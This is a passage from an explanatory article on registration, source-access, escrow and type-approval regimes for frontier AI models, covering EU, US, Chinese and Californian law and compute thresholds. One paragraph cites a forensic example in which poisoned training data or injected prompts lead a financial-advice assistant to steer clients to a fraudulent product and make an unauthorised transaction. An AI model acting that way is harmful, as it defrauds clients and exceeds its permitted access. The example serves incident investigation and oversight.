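# Registration and source-access regimes for advanced AI systems

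## What a regulator registers, inspects, stores and approves

Registration and source-access regimes legally require developers of advanced AI models to tell a public authority what they have built and, in the stronger versions, to let officials examine it. They usually cover frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability then available. The duties fall on the provider, the company or person that develops a model or system and puts it on the market. Other industries have long had such duties. Chemical suppliers in the European Union must file safety data on substances they make or import above one tonne a year, and US laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens must register and submit to inspection. AI providers in most countries had no comparable duty until recently. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) complained in *It's Time to Create a National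 Registry for Large AI Models* that policymakers knew only what companies had chosen to disclose about these models.

### The four instruments

A regulator's four main instruments are registration, source access, escrow and type approval. The table compares them with licensing and voluntary testing, which people easily mistake for them.

| Instrument | Question it answers | What the provider supplies | Can the state refuse? |
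|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | What exists, and who is responsible for it? | A description | Not if the filing is complete and true |
| Source access | What is inside? | Sight of code, weights or the running system | Not by itself |
| Escrow | Can anyone recover this exact version later? | A copy, to a third party | Not by itself |
| Type approval | May this version go on sale? | The version, with evidence that it meets the requirements | Yes, version by version |
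| Licensing | May this company do this kind of work? | Evidence about its practices, its models or both | Yes |
| Voluntary testing | What do tests show, where the developer agreed to them? | Whatever the agreement provides | No |

A register is an official list of models, systems or providers that a public body maintains from providers' filings. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes one for frontier models. Developers would report each qualifying model before public release, with its size, the computing power and data used in training, an outline of its architecture and the results of their own evaluations, and would confirm or correct the entry twice a year. Much of a register's value is that it gives officials somebody to call or sue, just as a company that registers must appoint an agent who can receive court papers. But the filing only describes the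 model. Under the scheme of Hadfield and colleagues, developers would never send the registry the model or its training data, so an official who doubts an entry would have nothing there to check it against.

Source access lets officials, or experts they appoint, check an AI system by examining its source code (the human-readable instructions from which a program is built), its weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which largely determine its outputs) or the system as it runs.

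Escrow is the deposit of code or weights with a third party, who releases them only on agreed conditions. Businesses have long used it to protect themselves if a software supplier collapses. A regulator would want it because providers replace their models, sometimes without notice. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists silent updates among the obstacles to reproducing what a system did in an incident. If the old version was deposited, someone can still run it. A regime can require escrow or inspection alone, since nobody has to read the deposited copy and an inspector doesn't have to keep one.

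Type approval is official approval of a design or version before sale, and it covers every identical copy. For example, an authority approves one car design, and the maker can then sell any number of cars that match it.

Licensing is the regime most similar to type approval, and the two overlap. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) point out in *Frontier AI Regulation* that a government can license either an activity or the entity that carries it out. They describe licences at two stages. A deployment licence would let a developer release a new frontier model widely once the model had met a set of safety standards, much as a drug company must test a drug before selling it. This comes close to type approval because the licence covers one model. A development licence would come earlier, before there is a finished model to approve, and might depend on whether the company can protect its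 models from theft.

Registration can closely resemble licensing. McKernon and colleagues want no licensing requirements or mandatory standards in a register. Hadfield and colleagues also present registration as a light duty, yet they would make it unlawful to deploy or use an unregistered model, and they list de-registration among the penalties for deceptive filing. The power to remove a model from the register is then much like the power to revoke a licence. The scheme is still a register because the ground for removal is a false or missing filing rather than a dangerous model.

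Voluntary testing can go deeper than any of these and still leave the state without a veto. In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers frequently gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed. This access depends on the developers' consent, and any improvements they make as a result are also voluntary.

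### The parts of an AI service

Each instrument must specify what it covers, and "the AI" is too vague because a service such as a chatbot has at least five parts that a provider could file, show or deposit separately.

Training code produces the model by reading the training data (the text, images or records from which the model learns) and adjusting the weights in small steps to improve the outputs. The result is a file of numbers. Inference code loads that file and computes an answer to a user's request. *The Open Source AI Definition*, published by the Open Source Initiative, defines a "model" as the architecture (the layout of the calculation), the parameters, including the weights, and the inference code. The deployment configuration is everything the provider sets up around the weights when the model is in use: the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before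 the user's message), filters, tools and numerical precision.

These parts shape behaviour at different times. Training code and training data affect it only through the weights, so a provider could delete both the day after training and the service would answer as before. The weights, the inference code and the configuration are used to produce every answer. The configuration is small but deserves attention because it can greatly change how a service behaves. If two services run the same weights but only one has filters that block questions about weapons, an outside tester would find them very different. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that such safeguards can hide how capable the underlying model is.

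Dehghantanha and Homayoun give an example of a failure that could start in any of several parts of an AI system. A financial advice firm uses another company's model as an assistant, with a system prompt, a document store, a record of customers' past dealings and a tool for carrying out transactions. Over some weeks the assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually it makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause might be poisoned data from a late round of training, a corrupted document in the store, hostile instructions inserted into a prompt, an update to the model, or a weak check on the transaction tool. A regulator who held only the weights could investigate the poisoned training data and perhaps the model update.

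### A loan rule in one line and in four numbers

Laws on software often speak of "source code", and for conventional software the phrase picks out the right thing. Suppose a lender decides on loans with this line:

`approve = income >= 30000 and missed_payments < 2`

An official who reads the line knows the lender's policy and can work out the answer for any applicant. The lender cannot change the policy without changing the line.

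Now suppose the lender learns the rule from past borrowers instead. The training code goes through their records and looks for the numbers that best separate those who repaid from those who did not. Say it settles on four, so that an applicant's score is

0.08 × income in thousands − 0.9 × missed payments + 0.15 × years at current address − 2.5

and the lender approves any score above zero. Someone with an income of 40,000, one missed payment and two years at the same address scores 3.2 − 0.9 + 0.3 − 2.5 = 0.1. The loan goes through, as it would have under the written rule. But the source code that makes the decision now looks like this:

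`approve = dot(weights, applicant) + bias > 0`

The line of code multiplies, adds up and compares the result with zero, and nothing in it is specific to lending. The lending policy is in a separate file of numbers that were produced by training, not written by anyone. If the lender retrains on somewhat different records and the number for missed payments comes out at −1.1, the same applicant scores −0.1 and is refused, even though the code is unchanged.

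Cooper, Frankle and De Sa (2022) explain in *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* that an engineer's code alone does not determine a person's credit score. Running the same training code several times on different subsets of the data produces several models, and so a spread of possible scores for one person. Some variation comes instead from PyTorch, a popular library for training models, which selects the fastest way to carry out the calculation while it runs. Those selections can alter the result. Once training stops, the finished classifier gives the same applicant the same answer every time, so a regulator has a definite version to approve.

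Under a statute that demands the lender's "source code", the regulator therefore gets the training procedure and a line of arithmetic, but not the lending policy. Naming weights explicitly is safer than stretching the term to cover them, because weights are not instructions that a person wrote or can read as such. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists source code and model weights as separate items that the Commission may request access to.

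A model with only four weights is still easy to interpret. Dividing 0.9 by 0.08 shows that one missed payment lowers an applicant's score as much as 11,250 less income would, and an official could ask whether that is fair. She might also ask why the model includes "years at current address" and whom that disadvantages, which she would need the data to answer. A frontier model can't be read this way, because it has billions of weights or more and none has a label like "missed payments".

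### Identifying a version by its hash

Type approval covers identical copies, and an escrow agent has to know that the deposit is genuine. Both need a way to tell whether two files are the same without comparing them number by number. They can use a hash, a short number computed from a file that in practice changes if any part of the file changes. The common method SHA-256 produces 64 characters for a file of any size, and always the same 64 for the same file. A register can therefore store the hash of a model's weights, and an inspector can later compute the hash of the file on the provider's server and compare the two. Nobody can in practice reconstruct a large file from its hash, so publishing the hash doesn't reveal the weights.

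A hash can show that a file has changed, but not by how much. Changing −0.9 in the loan model to −0.9000001 produces an entirely different hash, although almost no applicant would notice the change. Changing it to −1.1 also produces an entirely different hash. The hash identifies a file and carries no information about how the model behaves. It also covers only the data that was hashed. If the provider rewrites the system prompt, the hash of the weights stays the same, so hashes will reveal the change only if someone also hashes the configuration.

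### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Inspectors can have different levels of access to a model, and the usual terms for these levels come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines them. With black-box access, an inspector can only send inputs to a model and see its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as the probability it gave to each word it might have produced. White-box access is full access, so the inspector can examine the weights and internal computations, and can train the model further to see what it then does. The paper also describes "de facto white-box" access, in which inspectors can run any analysis they like on the model but cannot copy its weights.

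Casper and colleagues classify source code as "outside-the-box" access, separate from black-, grey- and white-box access to the model. The same category includes documentation, training data and the developer's internal test results. An inspector may therefore have full white-box access to a model without seeing its training code, or have all the code but no model to run.

Other writers define these terms differently. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts source code as part of white-box access and usually leaves out training data. For Dehghantanha and Homayoun, white-box access also includes training data, while grey-box access means holding a deployed service's logs, prompts and document stores, as the advice firm in their example does, with no view into the model. This has little in common with seeing word probabilities. Contracts and laws work better if they list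 the items covered, because a promise of "grey-box access" alone contains very little that anyone could enforce.

Charnock and colleagues treat the depth of access to a model, the information that comes with it, and the time allowed for studying it as separate questions. Two outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week to study the model.

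### From proposals to powers, 2023–2026

Calls for registers and licences came close together in 2023, after OpenAI's GPT-4 showed how fast the field was moving. Anderljung and colleagues asked for safety standards, registration, reporting and enforcement, but thought licences were warranted only for the highest-risk activities. They worried that early rules might become fixed before anyone understood the technology well. Hadfield and colleagues wanted governments to create a register immediately, for models near or slightly above GPT-4's capabilities, and decide about licences later. The two proposals were similar, and Gillian Hadfield co-wrote both papers.

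Over the next few years, much of the debate shifted from whether governments should know about these models to how closely outsiders should be able to inspect them. Companies had resisted such inspection early on. Casper and colleagues record that Google, lobbying on the draft EU AI Act in 2021, argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) sets out four levels of assurance that an outside audit might give and concludes that the top two are not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons.

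In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers of certain foundation models to share test results with the federal government, as Casper and colleagues note, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Since then the federal government has relied mainly on agreements. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the government's testing centre, which now has that name, is still tasked with making voluntary agreements. In September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Later that month President Trump and the heads of several large AI companies signed an accord on internal controls and independent outside auditors, which Trump called "morally binding".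 The accord states that it may in time make sense to turn these steps into law, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

The European Union's AI Act of June 2024 empowered the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models and request access to them, and a regulation of July 2026 set out how these requests work. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. A provider that receives a decision under the regulation must provide access to its model by the deadline set in the decision.

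## Setting up a register of AI models and systems

A legislator setting up a register must decide what each entry describes, which providers must file and when, what they must disclose, who may read the entries, and what happens to a provider that fails to register. Most of the published debate is about which providers must file, because the obvious test, the amount of computing used to train a model, works less well than it once did.

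### What an entry describes

A register could list developers, models, products or each organization's use of a product. For example, a developer might sell one model as a chatbot, a coding assistant and a service that other companies build on. One of those companies might use the model to build a program that sorts patients in emergency departments, and sell it to forty hospitals. A patient would want to look up what her hospital uses. An official who learns of a fault in the model would want the developer's phone number and a list of every product that contains the model.

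Hadfield et al. and McKernon et al. both chose the model as the unit of registration. Developers often release a model in several sizes, so McKernon et al. would let them register a family and keep full information up to date only for the members that are most capable on some measure. That would save paperwork, but an official investigating an incident with a small member of the family might find only the details of a larger model on file.

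Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should cover the company rather than individual models. Some of the risks they worry about have little to do with any one model's properties. A developer might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Other risks come from combining models. In one of their examples, a company has a very capable agent without dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model with it. Neither model is especially alarming until someone connects them.

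Ball and Ramakrishnan also compare drug regulation with bank regulation. US law regulates drugs product by product, which works because what a manufacturer does after a drug leaves the factory doesn't usually make that drug more dangerous. A failure in a bank's procedures, however, can make a safe product risky overnight, so much of banking law applies to the institution. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier developers are more like banks, and they count only five to ten of these developers in the United States.

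This is a good argument about where to place safety duties but a weaker one about what to list, because somebody investigating a harmful answer needs to find the version that produced it, and a company entry can't identify that version. Medical device companies in the United States register their establishments and list their devices, and a separate database records each device's identifier, model and version, as McKernon and colleagues describe. An AI register could similarly have one entry per company, with an entry beneath it for each model.

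Entries for products and their uses help the patient in the example, and the European Union's database for "high-risk" systems has entries of this kind. The provider of a product is often not the company that trained the model inside it. Under the amended AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company that commissions a system and sells it under its own name is the provider. An official tracing a fault from a model to the products that use it would therefore need each product's entry to name the model.

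### Which providers must file

The duty to file can depend on a model's training compute, its capabilities, its uses, or the size of the company. Hadfield and colleagues proposed a GPT-4-level threshold defined by both size and capability. McKernon and colleagues, writing a year later, wanted a threshold above every model then on the market but low enough to include the next generation. Any such threshold goes out of date. One set at GPT-4's level would now cover many models that are not considered frontier.

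Capability is an awkward trigger for registration, even though it is what regulators care about most. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that dangerous properties will probably emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure, and that experts disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to test for them. A capability trigger also gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, since finding one would bring legal duties, and the public currently depends on developers for most of what it knows about these risks.

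Triggers based on use can apply very widely. Texas's House Bill 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments from businesses that used AI in decisions about jobs, loans, insurance and much else. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, an employer who advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed to write an assessment, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. The EU uses a closed list of fields and exempts minor tasks, but it is difficult to decide which systems should be exempt.

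Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, avoids most of these problems. Developers know roughly what it will be in advance because they have to reserve the machines. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues offered 10^26 operations as an example of a simple threshold. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, used the same number, and so does the law California passed a year later. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

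### Estimating the compute of an invented model

A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens. A parameter is one of the model's learned numbers, and a token is a word or piece of a word. For each token, the training code runs the model forward to get a prediction, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. It then works backwards to find how much each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of six.

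Take an invented model, Heron, with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

Heron is over the European threshold and well under the Californian one. The developer would need to train a model of the same size on about 42 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. The table gives some variations.

| Model | Calculation | Operations | Over 10^25? | Over 10^26? |
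|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Heron built so that each token uses only 40 billion of its parameters | 6 × 40 billion × 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Heron Mini, with 40 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens that Heron wrote | 6 × 40 billion × 10 trillion | 2.4 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Heron Mini, counting the work of writing those tokens | as above, plus 2 × 400 billion × 10 trillion | 1.04 × 10^25 | Yes | No |

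The second row describes a "mixture of experts", a common design in which each token passes through only part of the network. Its weights file is as large as Heron's, but training it takes a tenth as many operations.

Heron Mini is a distilled model, meaning it was trained to imitate a larger one. Distillation can transfer much of a large model's skill to a small one. By the plain formula, training Heron Mini took less than a quarter of the European threshold. If the operations Heron performed to write the training text also count, the total slightly exceeds the threshold. With 9 trillion tokens instead of 10 trillion, however, that total would fall to 9.4 × 10^24, and the developer would have nothing to file. Neither total includes the 3.6 × 10^25 operations used to train Heron itself. If those counted, every model trained on Heron's output, however small, would exceed the threshold.

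A statute or its guidance has to settle such questions, and Ball and Ramakrishnan list several. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, so one question is whether the repeated work counts twice. Another is whether every later conversation adds to the total if a model keeps learning after release. Recital 111 of the AI Act partly addresses what to count by including synthetic data and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). Fine-tuning and other late stages of training used to make up roughly 1 percent of the total, but by 2025 industry observers put them at 10 to 20 percent, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan. A model whose main training run took 9 × 10^24 operations would therefore cross a 10^25 threshold if the later stages made up 15 percent of the total.

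Even a perfect count would leave out the computing a model uses while answering. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was trained to reason at length before replying, and it improved when given more time to reason. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below 10^26. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in those subjects.

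A lower threshold might catch small reasoning models like these, but it would also cover many models far from the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan would use the company's spending instead. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A company can't avoid this test by distilling a model, and a start-up that spends far less doesn't have to count operations. The set of companies at the frontier also changes more slowly than their models do. But a company could build something powerful for less than $1 billion a year, particularly if it learns from the outputs of a rival's model, and a test based only on spending would not cover it.

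Using more than one trigger is probably the safest choice for a register. Every model from a company above the spending threshold would need an entry, and so would any model above a compute threshold, whoever made it. The regulator would also need the power to add models that neither threshold covers, as the European Commission can under the AI Act.

### When to file

McKernon and colleagues propose that developers file just before public release. By then, developers know what they have built and have tested it, so the entry can be reasonably complete. But officials learn of a model only just before its release, and may never learn of one that the company keeps for internal use. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that uses a powerful model itself to make money on the financial markets.

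European law sets an earlier date for the largest models. The European Commission's *Article 52* page, which carries the text as amended in July 2026, gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". Recital 112 explains that training on this scale takes planning, so a provider can know before training ends that its model will cross the threshold. But the Act excludes research and development on a model before it goes on the market, and its duties for general-purpose models fall on providers who place one on the EU market. A developer that never intends to release a model can therefore argue that it does not have to notify the Commission.

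An early filing will contain little, since nobody can report test results for a half-trained model. A workable compromise is a short notice when training begins or crosses the threshold, giving the company, the planned size and a contact, followed by a full entry before first use, including use inside the company. McKernon and colleagues' twice-yearly confirmations would then keep the entry current, although a large change to a model might need a new registration.

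### What the entry contains

Besides the size, compute, architecture and test results, McKernon and colleagues would require developers to report:

- the developing organisation and what the model does
- whether the model is open-source
- the amount, type and provenance of the training data
- the hardware used in development, in general terms
- the security standards that protect the model's key components
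- how the developer monitors the model after release

Some proponents want a minimal register that draws mostly on information the developer already has. Hadfield and colleagues ask for less information: the model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities.

An official can use some of these items to check others. If a filing gives Heron's parameters and tokens but puts its training compute at 3.6 × 10^24 operations, the official can calculate that this is a tenth of what they imply. There may be an innocent reason, such as a mixture of experts, which the description of the architecture should reveal. The official can also check the figure against the hardware, because a given number of chips can do only so many operations in a month. Such calculations cannot show whether a developer tested its model fairly or left out a test that went badly.

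McKernon and colleagues' list does not include a hash of the model's weights, and a legislator should add one. Without it, an entry such as "Heron, 400 billion parameters" would fit next month's version equally well. Computing the hash of a file that size takes well under an hour. A developer that releases a new version every few weeks would need to add a new hash each time, but the rest of the entry could often stay the same.

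### Who may read it

Hadfield and colleagues wanted developers to file in confidence, and contrasted this with the draft AI Act of the time, which would have put details of foundation models in a public database. They accepted that the public should learn some things about these models, but thought protecting commercial details would encourage innovation. Secrecy also helps security, because a file describing how each leading developer protects its weights would be very useful to a thief. Hadfield and colleagues wanted a secure office inside an existing department, such as Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security, to run the register.

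Complete secrecy would defeat McKernon and colleagues' proposed ban on using unregistered models, which relies on customers asking developers for evidence of registration. Customers can't confirm that evidence unless the office publishes at least the names of registered models and whether each registration is still valid. The usual solution is a public index with a confidential file behind it, which is roughly what their phrase "pragmatically confidential" suggests. The index can include the model's hash, so that anyone who downloads a model could check its hash against the registered one.

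### What happens to a provider who does not file

McKernon and colleagues would enforce registration first by requiring customers to verify that a frontier model is registered before using it, and only then by fining the developer a percentage of its annual turnover. This order makes sense because a fine depends on an official discovering the missing entry, whereas a developer that sells to large companies deals regularly with their lawyers, who can check the register. Customer checks would be much less effective against a developer whose users are individuals or whose model anyone can download.

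Fines need to be large enough to matter to the companies that face them. California's law caps fines at $1 million per violation. The developers it can fine have annual revenues above $500 million, so one violation costs even the smallest of them less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The AI Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

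Hadfield and colleagues concede that most people who comply will mean no harm. They think the duty to register is still useful, because a developer that evades such a simple requirement has given the police a reason to look more closely. The duty also makes the case easier to prove, since a prosecutor needs to show only that the model met the threshold and was not registered, not that it was dangerous.

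### The European Union's two filing duties

European law requires one filing for the largest models and another for AI systems in sensitive fields. The first applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that includes models over the 10^25 threshold. The provider's notification must include information showing that the model meets the condition. At the same time, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

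The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has reported to it, which allows the law to cover a model like Heron Mini. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, using criteria in an annex to the Act. A provider that objects to a designation can request reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. The Commission must publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. Its AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

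The duty to register systems covers those the Act calls high-risk, which are used in fields such as schools, policing and the management of workers. As the European Commission's *Article 71* page sets out, providers enter their systems in an EU database, and public authorities enter their own use of them. Most of the database will be public and machine-readable. Entries on policing, migration and border control go into a restricted section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. Systems that help run roads or water, gas and electricity supplies go on national registers instead, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* for the database.

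The most contested entries are for systems that their providers consider exempt from the high-risk rules. A system in a sensitive field is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider makes that judgement itself but must still register the system. The Commission's proposal to simplify the Act would have dropped this requirement. Industry largely welcomed the idea, while civil society groups and some legislators feared a loophole, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. The law firm Cooley reports that Parliament and Council rejected it and agreed on a shorter form instead.

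The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, uses the shorter form. It removes from the entry for these systems the list of member states where the provider offers the system and the provider's short summary of why it considers the system exempt. Losing the summary matters more, because a journalist or a rival could have read it and spotted a weak justification. The provider must still document its reasoning, and national authorities can ask for it, but they will first need some reason to pick out that system.

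The database isn't open yet, so no one can say how well it works. Henning (2026), in *EU’s high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, reported in July that the Commission would establish it only in the second half of 2027. The Omnibus also left it unclear when companies must start registering. It postponed the rules that classify systems in the listed fields as high-risk, and most of the duties that follow, to 2 December 2027, but it did not postpone the article that requires registration, which is in a different section of the Act. On one reading, companies have therefore had to register since 2 August 2026, even though the database doesn't exist yet. A more sensible reading is that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, so there is nothing to register yet.

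The database will also start incomplete, because the European Union's amended Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin unless their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. A hiring program sold in November 2027 and never significantly redesigned could lawfully stay out of the database for as long as anyone uses it.

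### China and the American states

China has required AI filings for longer than any other country. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, cover services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Within ten working days of launch, the provider must file the type of algorithm, its field of use and a self-assessment with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The regulator publishes part of each filing and can revoke a filing if the provider used false material to obtain it.

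For generative AI, interim measures of August 2023 add a security assessment for services of the same kind. Under technical guidance from 2024, the provider prepares at least 2,000 test questions for this assessment, and at least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The regulator announced that 302 generative services had completed the filing by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. Another 105 applications built on models already on file had gone through a lighter registration with local offices. These numbers suggest that a large country can process hundreds of filings a year, but they don't show how many services launched without filing or how many applicants gave up.

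The United States has no federal register of frontier models, though a bill from Senator Mark Warner would create one. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a law under which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies have powers to verify the companies' claims. The law combines the model and company triggers. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning, and places heavier duties on those with revenues above $500 million.

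California law requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. A register of released models would miss this internal use. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the same office, normally within 15 days. But the law does not create an official list of models, so an official who wants to know which ones exist has to check the companies' websites.

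SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to Singer and colleagues. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Ball and Ramakrishnan had warned that states might adopt different rules for counting compute, so that the same model would be covered in one state and exempt in another.

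### How well public bodies have filed

The best evidence on compliance comes from governments that tried to register their own algorithms. In February 2024, Britain required central departments to contribute to its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a public record of the algorithms that government bodies use. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that by January 2025 the record held only 33 entries. In the United States, an executive order of December 2020 told federal agencies to publish inventories of their uses of AI. When the Government Accountability Office examined 23 agencies in December 2023, 20 had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses between them. Only five of the 20 had supplied complete information, and the others' inventories had gaps or errors.

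These bodies had no trade secrets to protect and were under direct orders to file. They also faced no real penalty, and nobody outside depended on the entries, so a hospital department could keep using an unlisted program without anyone noticing. Frontier developers, by contrast, are few and the press reports every release, so a missing entry would be conspicuous. Registers of systems and their uses are much more likely to have missing entries, as in Britain, because thousands of organisations have to recognise that a rule applies to them before they file.

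### Objections

Registration is a small burden for frontier companies, which spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model. McKernon and colleagues also limit the form largely to what the developer already knows. The threshold for registration can cause bigger problems. If it depends on a disputed count, companies have a reason to keep their models just below it. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect regulators to respond by auditing training runs, which would be expensive for both sides and make nobody safer. A threshold based on spending avoids much of this. The burden is a more serious concern for registers of systems, because many of the providers are small. The European Union wrote in the Omnibus that complying with the AI Act had been more burdensome than expected, and blamed late standards and slow national authorities.

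Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, worry about how a register would treat the fine-tuned versions that thousands of people make and share. If each version is a new model, and using an unregistered model is unlawful, then a student who adapts one for a class project must register it or break the law. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 avoid this by treating someone who modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For Heron that would be 1.2 × 10^25 operations, far more than any student could run. The Act also exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk or fall under its bans or transparency rules.

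These exemptions help people who adapt open-weight models but do little about the original release. Once the weights are public, removing the model from the register won't recall them, and the developer can no longer tell who is running them. A regulator therefore has to ask any questions about an open-weight model before release, which is a good reason to require a notice during training.

The objection that registration will turn into licensing is harder to dismiss, because some supporters of registration partly agree with it. Hadfield and colleagues call registration "an important foundational step" for cases where policymakers later want licences, such as models that manage the power grid. Registration can already be close to licensing, as in China, where a generative AI service has to pass a content test to complete its filing, so the filing works as permission to launch.

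Supporters can reply that a later legislature would have to vote openly for licences, and would design them better after learning from several years of filings. But officials can also turn the register into a licensing system without a vote, by delaying applications or repeatedly returning forms as incomplete. If using an unregistered model is illegal, a six-month delay has the same effect as a refusal. A legislator who wants only a register can prevent this in the statute. The office would have to accept any complete filing and hold a hearing before removing a model for a false entry. A filing would count as accepted if the office had not replied within, say, ten working days.

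## Giving a regulator the power to demand code and weights

An official who doubts an entry in a register needs a legal power to inspect the system it describes. The European Union has created two such powers, one over high-risk systems and one over general-purpose models, and has taken the first steps towards using the second. The United States has no equivalent law. Its government examines new models before release because developers agree to it, although events in 2026 made it less clear that they could refuse. Several bills in Congress would make access compulsory.

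### High-risk systems in the European Union

National market surveillance authorities, which check that products on sale comply with EU law, enforce the rules for high-risk systems. The authority is normally the financial supervisor for a bank's system and a data protection regulator for a police force's system. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, providers must give the authority full access to the documentation and the training, validation and test data that it needs for its work.

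Source code is harder to get. The authority must make a reasoned request, and it must need the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It must also have exhausted the tests and checks it can do with the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient.

Suppose an authority hears complaints that a program for sorting job applications marks down people who have taken parental leave. It would start with the documentation and the training data, which might show that past recruiters did the same. It could then submit pairs of applications that are identical except for a year's gap in employment. If the program consistently ranks the one with the gap lower, the authority has its evidence and no reason to ask for code. But if the program treats the same gap differently from one week to the next, and the documents don't explain why, a separate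 piece of code may be adjusting the scores. The authority can then make a good case for seeing that code.

Testing a system before reviewing its code is sensible, since tests require fewer resources and disclose fewer secrets. But this order also gives a reluctant provider grounds to object at each stage, because there is nearly always another test the authority could have tried first.

A bigger difficulty is that Article 74 gives access to "source code" and does not mention weights. For a learned system such as the loan model with four numbers, the authority could meet both conditions and receive only a line of code that multiplies and adds. It might be able to get the weights under the EU's general law on market surveillance, Regulation 2019/1020, which lets authorities demand data and information on the technical aspects of a product, including access to embedded software, where they need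 it to assess compliance. If weights count as such data, an authority can get them without meeting either condition, which would make them easier to obtain than the code that runs them. Otherwise, it has no clear right to them. Legislators seem unlikely to have intended either result.

A different part of the Act does cover access to weights. Annex VII sets rules for notified bodies, the independent organisations that assess some high-risk systems before sale. A notified body can also have full access to the datasets, and it must run its own tests if it isn't satisfied with the provider's. Once it has exhausted all other reasonable means of checking compliance, it can make a reasoned request for the "training and trained models", including their relevant parameters, which plainly covers weights. But providers assess most of the systems on the Act's list themselves, including hiring programs,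 without a notified body. Notified bodies mainly assess biometric systems and products that already need their review under other EU safety laws. Nobody outside the company has an express right to the hiring program's trained model, before or after sale.

National authorities have some useful powers that need no request. The general law lets them inspect without notice. It also lets them buy products under a cover identity and take them apart. Article 74 lets them do both remotely, so an official could open an account with the hiring program under an invented company name and test the version that customers get. Most of the requirements the official would be checking do not apply until December 2027, so nobody yet knows how readily authorities will ask for code or how courts will interpret the two conditions.

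### General-purpose models in the European Union

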